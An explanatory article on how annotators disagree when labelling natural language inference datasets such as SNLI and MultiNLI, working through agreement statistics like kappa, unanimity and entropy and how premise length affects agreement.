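# Annotator disagreement in natural language inference and the human ceiling on model scores

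## The inference task and how its labels are made

In natural language inference (NLI), a reader takes one text, the premise, as given and decides whether a second text, the hypothesis, follows from it. The reader labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis follows, contradiction if the premise contradicts it, and neutral if the premise leaves the question open. Researchers have used the task for two decades to test how well software understands language, at first under the name recognising textual entailment (RTE). The task also has practical uses. For example, a program that answers questions from documents has to find a passage that entails its answer. To score a model, researchers compare its answers with labels that people supplied, and people often disagree about those labels.

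*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,152 English sentence pairs. The paper includes a few pairs with the votes of all five annotators. For example, all five chose entailment for the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport".

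Another premise reads "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", with the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". It received three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction. The neutral votes are easy to understand, since a costume need not be a fairy costume. Whoever voted for entailment may have thought the added detail too small to matter. The contradiction vote is harder to explain and could be a mistake. These explanations are guesses, since the votes came without reasons.

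### Two definitions of entailment

In formal semantics, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which the premise is true. The organisers of the first RTE challenge, a shared test for inference systems held in 2005, wanted a definition closer to what search and question answering need. Under the definition in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006), entailment holds when "typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true", where T is the text and H the hypothesis. An earlier version, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), defined entailment in terms of inferring one meaning from another as people would typically interpret them. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still used the later wording.

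The two definitions can lead to different labels for ordinary sentences. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) considers the text "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" and the hypothesis that some of the passengers died. The text does not strictly entail the hypothesis, because "most survived" is still true if everyone survived. A typical reader infers that some died anyway, because a writer who knew of no deaths would have said "all". Background knowledge can also make the labels differ. Nearly everyone concludes from "There are Algerians in Paris" that there are Algerians in France, but this is not strictly entailed, because Paris could in principle come to belong to another country.

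The strict definition is also too broad in places. Under it, a self-contradictory text entails every statement, and a set of axioms entails theorems that no reader could work out. Dagan's definition is therefore narrower than the strict one in these cases, though looser in others.

Dagan and colleagues told their annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain. One text described a 1993 airport shootout that killed a cardinal. The annotators marked it as entailing that he died in 1993, although he could have survived into 1994. They could assume that a company has a CEO, but not that Yahoo paid 1.63 billion dollars for Overture. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), recount the argument that followed. Zaenen and colleagues wanted tighter rules about world knowledge and a clear line between what a text entails and what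 it merely suggests. Manning, later one of SNLI's authors, replied that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators and capture the inferences people make in practice. The field never formally settled the matter, but the large datasets have followed Manning's approach.

The choice of definition affects agreement in two ways. First, it changes what makes a label correct. On the strict definition, once the meanings of the words are fixed, the answer does not depend on how many people accept it, so if two annotators differ, at least one of them is wrong. On Dagan's definition, the answer depends on what a human would "typically" infer, but the definition sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether an inference that three readers in five would draw qualifies. Korman and colleagues propose a revision under which a typical reader would be *justified* in drawing the inference, which again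 allows for a majority to be mistaken.

Annotators also work from short instructions, which differ between datasets. Bowman and colleagues asked workers for captions that were "definitely" true, while *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) deliberately asked whether the hypothesis could "very probably" describe the same scene. Under either wording, each annotator has to decide how unlikely a possibility must be before they can ignore it. According to *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), annotators tend to vote for entailment when a hypothesis adds only a little new content, such as the words "said in the report", to something the premise already supports. A stricter annotator votes neutral on the same pair, even though both understand the sentences.

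One remedy is to split the entailment label, as the dataset behind *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) does by separating explicit from implied entailment. Six NLI experts checked the labels after being taught the distinction, and their majority judgment matched the given label on 96% of explicit entailments and 94% of implied ones. These figures measure how often a panel of experts confirms existing labels, not how often two ordinary readers would agree.

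Labeling contradictions requires a convention about whether two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. These contradict each other if they describe the same event, and are neutral if they may describe different ones. Always assuming a shared event would be absurd, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about someone's lunch. SNLI reduces the problem by having both sentences describe a single photo.

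### From a requested label to a gold label

SNLI's premises are photo captions from an existing collection, Flickr30k. Bowman and colleagues showed each caption, without its photo, to a worker on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The worker wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the example captions in the instructions described animals outdoors, puppies chasing a stick, and pets sitting on a couch. Workers therefore wrote each sentence to fit a given label, which keeps the three labels about equally common. That balance matters for the agreement statistics below.

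For about a tenth of the pairs, the team then asked four other workers to choose a label without knowing which one the writer had intended, giving each of these pairs five labels, including the writer's. After catching some random guessing in an early batch, the team restricted this job to about 30 trusted people. If at least three of the five labels matched, that label became the gold label, which counts as correct in the dataset. If no label got three votes, the team marked the pair with a dash and left it out of training and evaluation.

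The writer's vote differs from the other four because the writer was asked to produce a caption for a given label, while the other annotators read the finished pair and judged it. A poor "definitely true" caption still counts as its writer's vote for entailment. Roughly 513,000 pairs never went to the four extra annotators, so the writer's label is the only one they have. All of the test pairs went through the vote.

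The first RTE challenge discarded pairs on which annotators disagreed, whereas SNLI keeps a contested pair as long as three annotators agree on its label. For RTE, one annotator created and judged each pair, and a second judged it independently. The organisers removed the roughly 20% on which the two differed, and one organiser then removed a further 13% that looked controversial. When outside teams later relabelled parts of the remaining set, they matched the gold labels 91% to 96% of the time. That agreement is high, but it was measured after the organisers had removed the disputed pairs.

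A second panel can also choose a different label. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) had five people relabel 225 SNLI pairs originally labeled neutral. The new majority chose entailment for 31 of them. The researchers picked pairs to cover cases where the photo might change the answer, so 31 in 225 is not an estimate of SNLI's general error rate. The new votes also don't show that the old ones were wrong.

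### Measuring agreement

Several statistics summarise votes like these, and their values can differ widely on the same data. The consensus rate is the share of items on which a majority of annotators, at least three of five in SNLI, chose the same label. The unanimity rate is the share on which all of them did. Both discard information, because the consensus rate counts a 3–2 split the same as a 5–0 vote, and the unanimity rate doesn't count a 4–1 vote at all.

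Pairwise agreement uses all the votes. It is the chance that two annotators drawn at random give the same item the same label. Five annotators make ten pairs. On the umbrella item the three neutral voters form three agreeing pairs and nobody else agrees with anyone, so pairwise agreement is 3/10. In general, if *n* annotators label item *i*, and *n<sub>ij</sub>* of them choose label *j*, agreement on that item is

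$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

and the figure for a dataset is the average over its items, $\bar P$.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), point out that two people labelling at random would agree half the time with two equally likely labels and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the others. If there are two categories and 95% of items belong to one of them, two annotators who guess in those proportions would agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

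Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. Let *p<sub>j</sub>* be the share of all votes, across all items and annotators, that went to label *j*. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of the squares of these shares, and kappa is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values are possible. The five sample pairs in the SNLI paper are convenient for practice.

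| Premise and hypothesis, in brief | Votes | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Man inspects a uniform; man sleeps | C C C C C | 1.0 |
| Two men smile; they laugh at cats | N N E N N | 0.6 |
| Race car before a crowd; lonely road | C C C C C | 1.0 |
| Soccer game; men play a sport | E E E E E | 1.0 |
| Costumed woman; fairy costume | N N E C N | 0.3 |

Average pairwise agreement is 3.9/5, or 0.78. Of the 25 votes, 11 went to contradiction, 7 to neutral and 7 to entailment, or shares of 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28. The squares of these shares add up to about 0.35, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or about 0.66. On the same votes, the consensus rate is 100% and the unanimity rate is 60%. All four numbers are correct, but a paper that reports only one of them can make its data look either perfectly reliable or rather unreliable.

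*Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that kappa can be sensitive to an uneven mix of labels and that it assumes the same number of annotations for every item. Kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so a disagreement between entailment and contradiction counts no more than one between entailment and neutral. Artstein and Poesio stress that agreement does not establish correctness, since two observers can share a prejudice.

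These are all figures for a whole dataset. For a single item the fullest record is its label distribution, the shares of annotators who chose each label. The umbrella pair's distribution is 60% neutral, 20% entailment and 20% contradiction. Entropy condenses such a distribution into one number for how spread out it is:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is label *j*'s share of the votes on that one item, and a label with no votes adds nothing. Entropy is 0 bits when everyone agrees and about 1.585 bits when three labels are equally common. Five votes cannot divide equally among three labels, so the highest value a five-vote item can reach is 1.52. Riedler and colleagues counted how often each pattern of votes occurred among their 225 relabelled pairs:

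| Pattern of five votes | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0-0 | 1.0 | 0 | 105 |
| 4-1-0 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 68 |
| 3-2-0 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 39 |
| 3-1-1 | 0.3 | 1.37 | 9 |
| 2-2-1 | 0.2 | 1.52 | 4 |

The consensus rate here is 98%, but only 47% of items are unanimous. Pairwise agreement is 73%, and mean entropy is 0.47 bits. Entropy is a coarse measure with five votes, because changing one vote on a unanimous item raises it from 0 to 0.72 bits.

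Kappa for this set would depend heavily on the mix of labels. With three equally common labels, 73% pairwise agreement gives a kappa of about 0.60. If instead 80% of the votes were neutral, 15% entailment and 5% contradiction, the same 73% would give about 0.20. A low kappa can therefore mean annotators disagreed a lot, or that most items had the same label.

### Grading against a vote

A model's accuracy on SNLI is the share of test pairs on which its answer matches the gold label. For the umbrella pair, only "neutral" counts as correct. A model that answers "entailment" gets no credit, though one annotator in five gave that answer. It also gets no credit for calling the soccer pair a contradiction, which no annotator did. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue that grading against an aggregated label is appropriate only if people tend to resolve uncertainty in the same way. They found that many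 disagreements persist when more people vote.

Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* lists published results, with test accuracy rising from 78.2% for the best of Bowman and colleagues' 2015 models to 93.1% for a 2021 model. The 2021 model looks better at the task than individual annotators, who matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, but that label was set by a majority vote that included each annotator's own.

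## Reading SNLI's agreement figures

The 89.0% is one of several agreement figures that Bowman and colleagues published after validating 56,951 of SNLI's pairs. Each of these pairs has one vote from its writer and four from validators. There were about 2,500 writers, but the team cut the validators to about 30 trusted workers after catching some random guessing, so most of the votes on a typical pair come from a small, selected group. In their talk slides, *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues report about 20 cases of fraud, most of them random guessing during validation. They also mention bonuses for validators and about 100 discarded pairs, some with source captions such as "The image didn't load".

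The published figures are easier to judge when compared with random votes. If five people each pick one of three labels at random, there are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 equally likely outcomes. All five votes match in 3 of them, exactly four match in 30, exactly three match in 120, and no label gets three votes in the remaining 90.

| Figure | SNLI | Five random votes |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus (at least three votes match) | 98.0% | 63.0% |
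| Unanimity | 58.3% | 1.2% |
| Individual label equals gold label | 89.0% | 64.7% |
| Individual label equals author's label | 85.8% | 46.7% |
| Gold label equals author's label | 91.2% | 40.7% |
| No gold label | 2.0% | 37.0% |

### What each figure can show

The 98% consensus rate is the most quoted of SNLI's agreement figures, but it is the weakest evidence that annotators agree. Five annotators guessing at random among three labels would reach a consensus on 63% of pairs (153 of the 243 possible outcomes), and fairly unreliable annotators would get close to 98%. If each annotator independently had an 80% chance of choosing the most natural label and otherwise picked one of the other two at random, about 96% of pairs would still reach a consensus, but only 33% would be unanimous.

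Unanimity is much harder to reach by luck, so 58.3% is strong evidence that annotators read most of these pairs the same way, but it does not show that everyone would. If one person in ten would dissent on a pair, five annotators drawn at random still have a 59% chance of all agreeing. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original votes matched. The average entropy was 0.31 bits, close to the 0.33 bits of a 47–3 split, so a small minority of people often disagree with a label that five annotators chose unanimously.

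The 89.0% figure has a high chance baseline because it compares votes with a gold label that those same votes set. A pair gets a gold label only if at least three of its five votes agree. Random votes would therefore match the gold label 65% of the time on the pairs that had one, not the 33% one might expect with three labels. The 89.0% is still well above chance, but the relevant baseline is 65%.

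The 85.8% needs a similar correction. The slides describe it as a share of "total labels", which suggests that it includes the writer's own label, and that label always matches itself. Removing it leaves (5 × 0.858 − 1)/4, or about 82%, as the rate at which the four new annotators chose the writer's intended label. This is probably the most useful figure for judging how well one person's label predicts another's, but Bowman and colleagues didn't publish it in that form.

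Comparing gold labels with authors' labels matters most for the training data. In 6.8% of validated pairs, the gold label differs from the author's, which means at least three of the four new annotators agreed on a different label. Another 2.0% have no gold label. If the unvalidated pairs resemble the validated ones, a vote would change or remove the label on 8.8% of them, or roughly 45,000 pairs.

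Fleiss' kappa is 0.70 overall. Bowman and colleagues also give it for each label: 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. A single-label kappa measures how much more often than chance a second annotator chooses that label when the first one has. Since the three labels are about equally common in SNLI, these values convert to plain percentages:

$$P(\text{second chooses } j \mid \text{first chooses } j) \approx \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\kappa_j$$

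If one annotator labels a sentence pair as contradiction, a second does the same about 85% of the time. The figure is 81% for entailment and 73% for neutral. The overall kappa converts to a pairwise agreement of 80%, so two annotators drawn at random give different labels to one sentence pair in five. Bowman and colleagues call the agreement "extremely high", which is fair for the consensus rate but overstates pairwise agreement.

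Neutral probably scores lowest because it lies between the other two labels. An annotator who is a little stricter or looser than the rest will switch between neutral and one of the other labels, but rarely between entailment and contradiction. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, point out that neutral is the most common label among low-agreement pairs in the SNLI and MultiNLI samples they discuss, and the least common among unanimous ones. (MultiNLI is a later dataset built the same way from more varied texts.) They think the label covers two situations, one where the annotator finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, and one where there are strong reasons for both, for instance because a sentence has two readings. SNLI's instructions don't separate the two, since they require only something that "might be" true.

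### Reconstructing the votes

None of these figures says how many pairs split 4–1 and how many scraped through with three votes. That can be worked out. Let *b* be the share of pairs on which exactly four votes match and *c* the share on which exactly three do. Unanimous pairs make up 58.3% and pairs without a gold label 2.0%, so *b* and *c* together are 39.7%. On a 4–1 pair 80% of votes match the gold label, and on a pair with a bare majority 60% do. Assuming that the 89.0% covers only pairs that have a gold label,

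$$\frac{0.583 + 0.8b + 0.6c}{0.98} = 0.890, \qquad b + c = 0.397$$

which gives *b* ≈ 0.255 and *c* ≈ 0.142. This is a reconstruction, not a published count, and rounding in the published figures could move either value by about half a percentage point.

The published kappa of 0.70 is a check on the reconstructed patterns, because the equations did not use it. The patterns imply a pairwise agreement between 78% and 80%, depending on how many of the bare majorities were 3–2 and how many were 3–1–1. With three equally common labels, that is a kappa of 0.67 to 0.70. In the 225 pairs that Riedler and colleagues relabelled, 3–2 splits outnumbered 3–1–1 splits by 39 to 9, and the same mix here would give a kappa of 0.69.

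A better check is to count the votes. In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi (2026) counted them for SNLI's development set, the 10,000 pairs set aside for tuning models, while testing whether words such as "only" and "not" are associated with disagreement. Choi dropped 14 pairs that had four votes instead of five, leaving 9,986.

| Votes for the most common label | Five random votes | All validated pairs (reconstructed) | Development set (counted) |
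|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1.2% | 58.3% | 54.9% |
| Four | 12.3% | 25.5% | 28.5% |
| Three | 49.4% | 14.2% | 15.1% |
| Two (no gold label) | 37.0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The two SNLI columns are close, but they need not match exactly because they cover different sets of pairs. The development set has somewhat more disagreement than the validated pairs as a whole. Readers who need exact vote patterns can count them from the released data, as Choi did. The reconstruction is useful for datasets that publish only summaries.

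The count also supports the assumption that the 89.0% covers only pairs with a gold label. If it covered all pairs, the same algebra would put bare majorities at only 5%, a third of what Choi found. Other papers do calculate agreement over all pairs. In *OCNLI*, Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020) built a Chinese dataset with the same five-vote procedure. In the part that follows the English procedure most closely, 62.1% of pairs were unanimous, 82.2% had at least four matching votes and 98.6% had at least three. Those shares reproduce the published agreement figure of 88.1%, to within a tenth of a point, only if pairs without a gold label are counted. Calculated the way SNLI's figure apparently was, it would be 89.3%. A reader who compared 88.1% with 89.0% would wrongly conclude that the Chinese annotators agreed slightly less.

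SNLI's disagreement is concentrated on certain pairs, which is visible in the vote patterns but not in the summary figures. Suppose disagreement came only from slips, with every annotator missing the obvious label 10% of the time on every pair. Then 59% of pairs would be unanimous, much as in SNLI, but 33% would split 4–1 and only 7% would have a bare majority. SNLI has about twice as many bare majorities as that, because some pairs are harder to agree on than others, whether because the sentences are unclear or people apply different standards.

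Gold labels decided by a bare majority can also be unstable. Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of the 1,514 development pairs whose gold label had exactly three votes. The majority label changed for a quarter of them. In one pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original vote was three to two for entailment, and the new one was 93 to 7 for neutral. Either vote would count as a consensus under the rule used for the 98% figure.

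### Comparing datasets with different numbers of votes

Many datasets have two or three annotators per item instead of five, and unanimity is easier to reach with fewer people. To see how much easier, imagine keeping only three of SNLI's five votes on each pair, chosen at random. A unanimous pair stays unanimous. On a 4–1 pair, 4 of the 10 possible trios leave out the dissenter. On a pair with a bare majority, only 1 trio in 10 consists of the three matching votes, and a pair without a majority can never produce three matching votes. Three-vote unanimity is therefore

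$$0.583 + 0.4 \times 0.255 + 0.1 \times 0.142 \approx 0.70$$

The same annotators would be unanimous on 70% of the same 56,951 pairs, instead of 58%. By Choi's counts for the development set, the figure would rise from 55% to 68%.

For an item with *n* votes, of which *n<sub>ij</sub>* went to label *j*, the chance that *m* votes drawn at random all match is

$$U_i(m) = \sum_j \binom{n_{ij}}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}$$

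Averaging this over all items gives the unanimity rate the dataset would have with *m* annotators. With *m* = 2, this rate is the pairwise agreement.

| Votes per pair | Unanimity in SNLI (from the reconstruction) | Unanimity by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78–80% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 70% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 63% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 58% | 1.2% |

Unanimity rates are comparable once the dataset with more votes per item is converted down to the number of votes in the other. A dataset with three annotators and 66% unanimity has less agreement than SNLI, whose 58% unanimity with five annotators would be 70% with three. Converting upward doesn't work without further assumptions, because three matching votes don't show whether a fourth annotator would have disagreed. If a paper gives neither the vote patterns nor enough figures to reconstruct them, pairwise agreement is the best substitute, since its expected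 value does not depend on the number of annotators. Kappa shares that property but also depends on the mix of labels.

Consensus rates are harder to compare because the threshold also changes. With three annotators, a majority means two matching votes, which random voters would reach 78% of the time, compared with 63% for a majority among five. A 95% consensus rate among three annotators is therefore less impressive than the same rate among five.

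### Why the figures run high

Several features of SNLI's design raise its agreement figures. This limits what we can infer from them about how often ordinary readers would agree on ordinary text, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

The author's vote counts towards the gold label even though the author never judged the finished pair as a reader. In the reconstruction, 14.2% of pairs have a bare majority of three votes, and the author was outvoted on 6.8% of pairs. Even if every outvoted author was on a bare-majority pair, that leaves 7.4% of pairs on which the gold label had the author's vote and the votes of only two of the four new annotators. One of these is the umbrella pair, which its author intended as neutral. The four people who read it afterwards split two for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction, so it would have had no majority without the author's vote.

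The 89.0% agreement between individual annotators and the gold label is inflated because each annotator's own label helps determine the gold label. Comparing each annotator with only the other four would give a lower figure. The unanimity rate and kappa are not raised this way.

Because workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a requested label, they tended to write clear examples of it. For *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* (Bowman, 2016), one of SNLI's creators tagged 100 random test pairs by hand. Nine hypotheses added a restrictive phrase, adjective or adverb to the premise, such as changing "There is a duck" to "There is a large duck", and eight of those were neutral. All three hypotheses of the form "There is X" were entailments. Pairs that arise in real use, such as a claim and a passage from a search engine, are not written to make the answer clear.

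Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) give some idea of the size of this effect in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*. They collected some pairs by asking workers to write hypotheses, and used software to assemble others from similar or translated sentences. Five people labelled each of about 250 test pairs per set, including the hypothesis's writer where there was one.

| Source of the hypothesis | Individual label equals gold label | No gold label |
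|---|---|---|
| Written to a label, news | 78.7% | 13.1% |
| Matched by software, news | 72.9% | 15.8% |
| Written to a label, Wikipedia | 76.4% | 10.0% |
| Matched by software, Wikipedia | 74.1% | 11.9% |
| Translated by software, Wikipedia | 72.8% | 14.6% |

Agreement is two to six points higher on the written pairs. Writing hypotheses to fit a label does not explain all of this difference, because the written pairs also include an author's vote and the software-matched news hypotheses were about twice as long. With so few pairs, the smaller gaps could also be noise.

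The choice of annotators seems to matter more. Vania and colleagues followed MultiNLI's procedure for their written pairs, yet individual labels matched the gold label 10 to 12 points less often than in MultiNLI, and five to seven times as many pairs had no gold label. They attributed this to the workers. MultiNLI had used an organised group hired through a company, while theirs came from the open Mechanical Turk marketplace, although each had completed at least 5,000 tasks with a 99% approval rate. The source texts also differed, and their annotators could answer "I don't understand", so the workers may not explain the whole gap. Still, it suggests that SNLI's pool of 30 trusted workers raised its agreement well above what an open crowd would have produced. Bowman and colleagues instead argue that SNLI's kappa is "likely to be conservative" because their annotator pool was large and uneven.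 That description fits the 2,500 writers better than the validators, who cast four of every five votes.

Both captions in an SNLI pair describe the same scene, so annotators rarely have to wonder whether they concern the same event. Bowman says the captions make it easy "to collect reliable judgments from untrained annotators" but leave things out, including reasoning about time and about people's opinions and beliefs. MultiNLI brings these back by drawing on ten genres of speech and writing, and its agreement figures are almost the same as SNLI's, with 58.2% unanimity and 98.2% consensus.

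## Does agreement fall as texts grow longer?

Longer texts seem likely to cause more disagreement, since readers have more chances to miss something. MultiNLI allows a fairly clean first test. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, followed SNLI's procedure closely but used premises that were 58% longer on average.

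| Figure | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Mean premise length | 14.1 words | 22.3 words |
| Unanimity | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual label equals gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Individual label equals author's label | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| Gold label equals author's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| No gold label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Agreement hardly changed, but eight extra words is a small increase, and other differences could hide a small effect. Williams and colleagues avoided sources that would be too difficult for untrained annotators, and their organised group of workers may also have raised agreement.

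### Ten genres of MultiNLI

The same paper reports premise length and agreement for each genre, with about 4,000 validated pairs per genre. Agreement here means the share of individual labels that match the gold label.

| Genre | Mean premise length (words) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 14.4 | 89.4% |
| Face-to-face conversation | 18.1 | 89.5% |
| Fundraising letters | 20.0 | 90.1% |
| 9/11 Commission report | 20.6 | 90.1% |
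| Slate magazine | 21.4 | 87.1% |
| Government documents | 24.4 | 87.4% |
| Travel guides | 24.9 | 89.9% |
| Oxford University Press non-fiction | 25.7 | 88.1% |
| Telephone conversation | 25.9 | 88.3% |
| Verbatim (posts on linguistics) | 28.3 | 87.3% |

Genres with longer premises tend to have lower agreement. The correlation is −0.53, and a straight line fitted to the ten data points falls by 0.15 percentage points per extra word. But ten data points are too few to be sure of the slope. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.35 to +0.04, so the data are compatible with no effect.

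Genres of almost equal length also differ in agreement by far more than the fitted line predicts. Travel guides and government documents are half a word apart in mean length and 2.5 points apart in agreement. The 9/11 report and Slate are less than a word apart in length and three points apart in agreement, a gap that corresponds to about 20 words on the fitted line. One of the sample pairs from Slate has a four-word premise, "I am a lacto-vegetarian", and the hypothesis is that the speaker enjoys cheese too much to give up dairy. Three of the four validators chose neutral and one chose entailment. They presumably disagreed about how much to assume from a person's diet, which is unrelated to length.

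### Four captions instead of one

The dataset in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises*, by Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier, comes closer to isolating length because it uses the same kind of text as SNLI. Each premise combines four Flickr30k captions that different people wrote for one photo, and averages 53 words. The hypotheses average 5.3 words, compared with 8.3 in SNLI. Five crowdworkers labelled each of 10,000 items.

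On average, 70% of the annotators chose an item's final label (82% for entailment, 78% for contradiction and only 42% for neutral), compared with 89% in SNLI. Ten percent of items had no majority label, five times SNLI's rate. If agreement fell with length at the same rate as in MultiNLI over this range, 39 extra words would lower it by about six points, not the observed 19.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the final labels. Lai and colleagues settled the labels by hand for the 10% of items without a majority and for another 16% that split three to two between entailment and contradiction. They report that 18% of the final labels differ from a majority vote. The items without a majority account for 10 of those 18 points, so the researchers must have overruled the majority on the other 8% of items, or about half of the entailment–contradiction splits. At most two of the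 five annotators had chosen the final label on those items. If the researchers changed the label to neutral, no annotator had chosen it, which would help explain the 42%.

SNLI's 89% measures agreement with the majority vote, on pairs that have one. A rough conversion puts the four-caption dataset on the same basis:

$$\frac{0.70 + 0.08\,(0.6 - a) - 0.10\,b}{0.90}$$

Here *a* is the share of annotators who agreed with the final label on the overruled items, between 0 and 0.4, and *b* is the same share on the items with no majority, between 0.2 and 0.4. The result is between 75% and 81%, about 8 to 14 points below SNLI. This fall is still larger than the slope predicts but much smaller than 19 points.

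Several other differences could explain some or all of the remainder. The "very probably" wording left annotators more room to apply their own standards than SNLI's "definitely", and the instructions added that unmentioned details were usually safe to assume. In one example, the captions describe three construction workers on a roof, one taking a break, and the hypothesis is "A man smoking a cigarette". The final label is neutral, but an annotator who followed the advice about unmentioned details might have said yes.

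The hypotheses were also simplified captions, either of the same photo or of an unrelated one, rather than sentences written to fit a label. The researchers kept only those that shared at most half of their words with the premises, which removed easy entailments in which the hypothesis just repeats part of the premise. The average overlap was 28%, against 44% in SNLI. All of these choices would probably lower agreement even if the premise were a single caption.

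Lai and colleagues collected data that could separate the effects. For the 1,000 development items, three workers also judged the hypothesis against each caption on its own. The researchers used these votes to show that the task requires combining captions. On 22% of items, none of the four single-caption labels matched the label for the full set, and on average 43% of the single-caption labels matched it. One could use the same votes to test whether people agree more on the same hypotheses when they see one caption than when they see four.

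### Paragraphs

The RTE challenges used progressively longer texts. According to *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, texts in that round ran to 100 words, compared with an average of about 40 in the previous round, while hypotheses stayed at around eight words. The organisers also stopped editing the texts, so annotators had to deal with typographical errors and work out what pronouns referred to.

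Agreement figures from different RTE rounds can't be reliably compared. In the first round, agreement was about 80% before the organisers removed disputed pairs and 91% to 96% afterwards. If a later round with longer texts reports higher agreement, the comparison depends on the stage at which the organisers measured it. The fourth round also increased the number of labels from two to three, which by itself makes agreement harder.

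Filtering also distorts the figures for Adversarial NLI, a dataset of passages that mostly run from 20 to 94 words. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write hypotheses that fitted a given label but fooled a model. Two other people then checked each successful attempt, and a third broke ties. There were three rounds, each using stronger models than the last. Fleiss' kappa for the writer and the first two checkers was 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 in the three rounds, compared with 0.70 for SNLI.

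These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that paragraphs cause no extra disagreement, because they cover only the development and test sets, which contain only confirmed examples. In each of these examples, at least one of the first two checkers agreed with the writer, so the three votes can only split 3–0 or 2–1. If the three labels are equally common, kappa then equals the share of unanimous examples, which means about 70% of the kept examples were unanimous. SNLI's rate is the same when converted to three votes, but it includes the disputed pairs.

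The paper also reports that checkers matched the author's label 86.1%, 84.6% and 83.9% of the time in the three rounds, compared with 85.8% for SNLI. Those percentages don't add independent evidence. If a share *u* of kept examples is unanimous and each of the others has one dissenting checker, the first two checkers match the author (1 + *u*)/2 of the time. Substituting the three kappas for *u* gives exactly the published percentages, so the percentages must describe the same filtered examples as the kappas.

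About 18.5% of the hypotheses workers wrote fooled the model, but checkers confirmed only about half of these, or 9.5% of the total. Many of the rest were probably writers' mistakes rather than difficult passages, because a model that answers correctly still counts as fooled if the writer chose the wrong label. The confirmed examples seem sound. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020), a linguist reviewed all 3,200 development examples and disagreed with the gold label on only 2% to 3% of them.

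The small fall in kappa across the rounds isn't evidence that longer texts lower agreement either. Most of the fall came between the first and second rounds, which used the same kind of Wikipedia passage, chosen in the same way.

### Documents

With documents of several hundred words, researchers usually ask whether the document supports a statement fully, partly or not at all, instead of whether the statement is entailed, neutral or contradicted. The figures most comparable to SNLI's come from *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023). For its SALAD dataset, three people judged whether a set of documents averaging 396 words supported sentences from AI-written answers. All three agreed on 70% of sentences, only two agreed on about 26%, and all three differed on 3.4%.

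With three votes per example, SNLI's labels are also unanimous 70% of the time, although its premises are less than a twentieth as long. The match is less impressive given SALAD's mix of labels, with 59% of sentences supported, 35% unsupported and only 6% partly supported. Three people guessing in those proportions would all agree 25% of the time, compared with 11% for three equally common labels. Many sentences were also easy to judge. One system stayed so close to its sources that 95% of its sentences were supported, while two others answered without seeing any documents, and most of their sentences were not supported.

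Correcting for chance lowers SALAD's agreement below SNLI's. Its voting patterns imply pairwise agreement of about 79% and, given its mix of labels, a kappa of roughly 0.60, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. The 0.71 that Chen and colleagues report is not comparable with SNLI's kappa because it is Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles Fleiss' kappa but can treat some disagreements as smaller than others. Even if the labels were equally common, 79% pairwise agreement would give an unweighted alpha of only 0.68, so the published alpha probably gives partial credit when, for example, one person chooses "supported" and another "partially supported".

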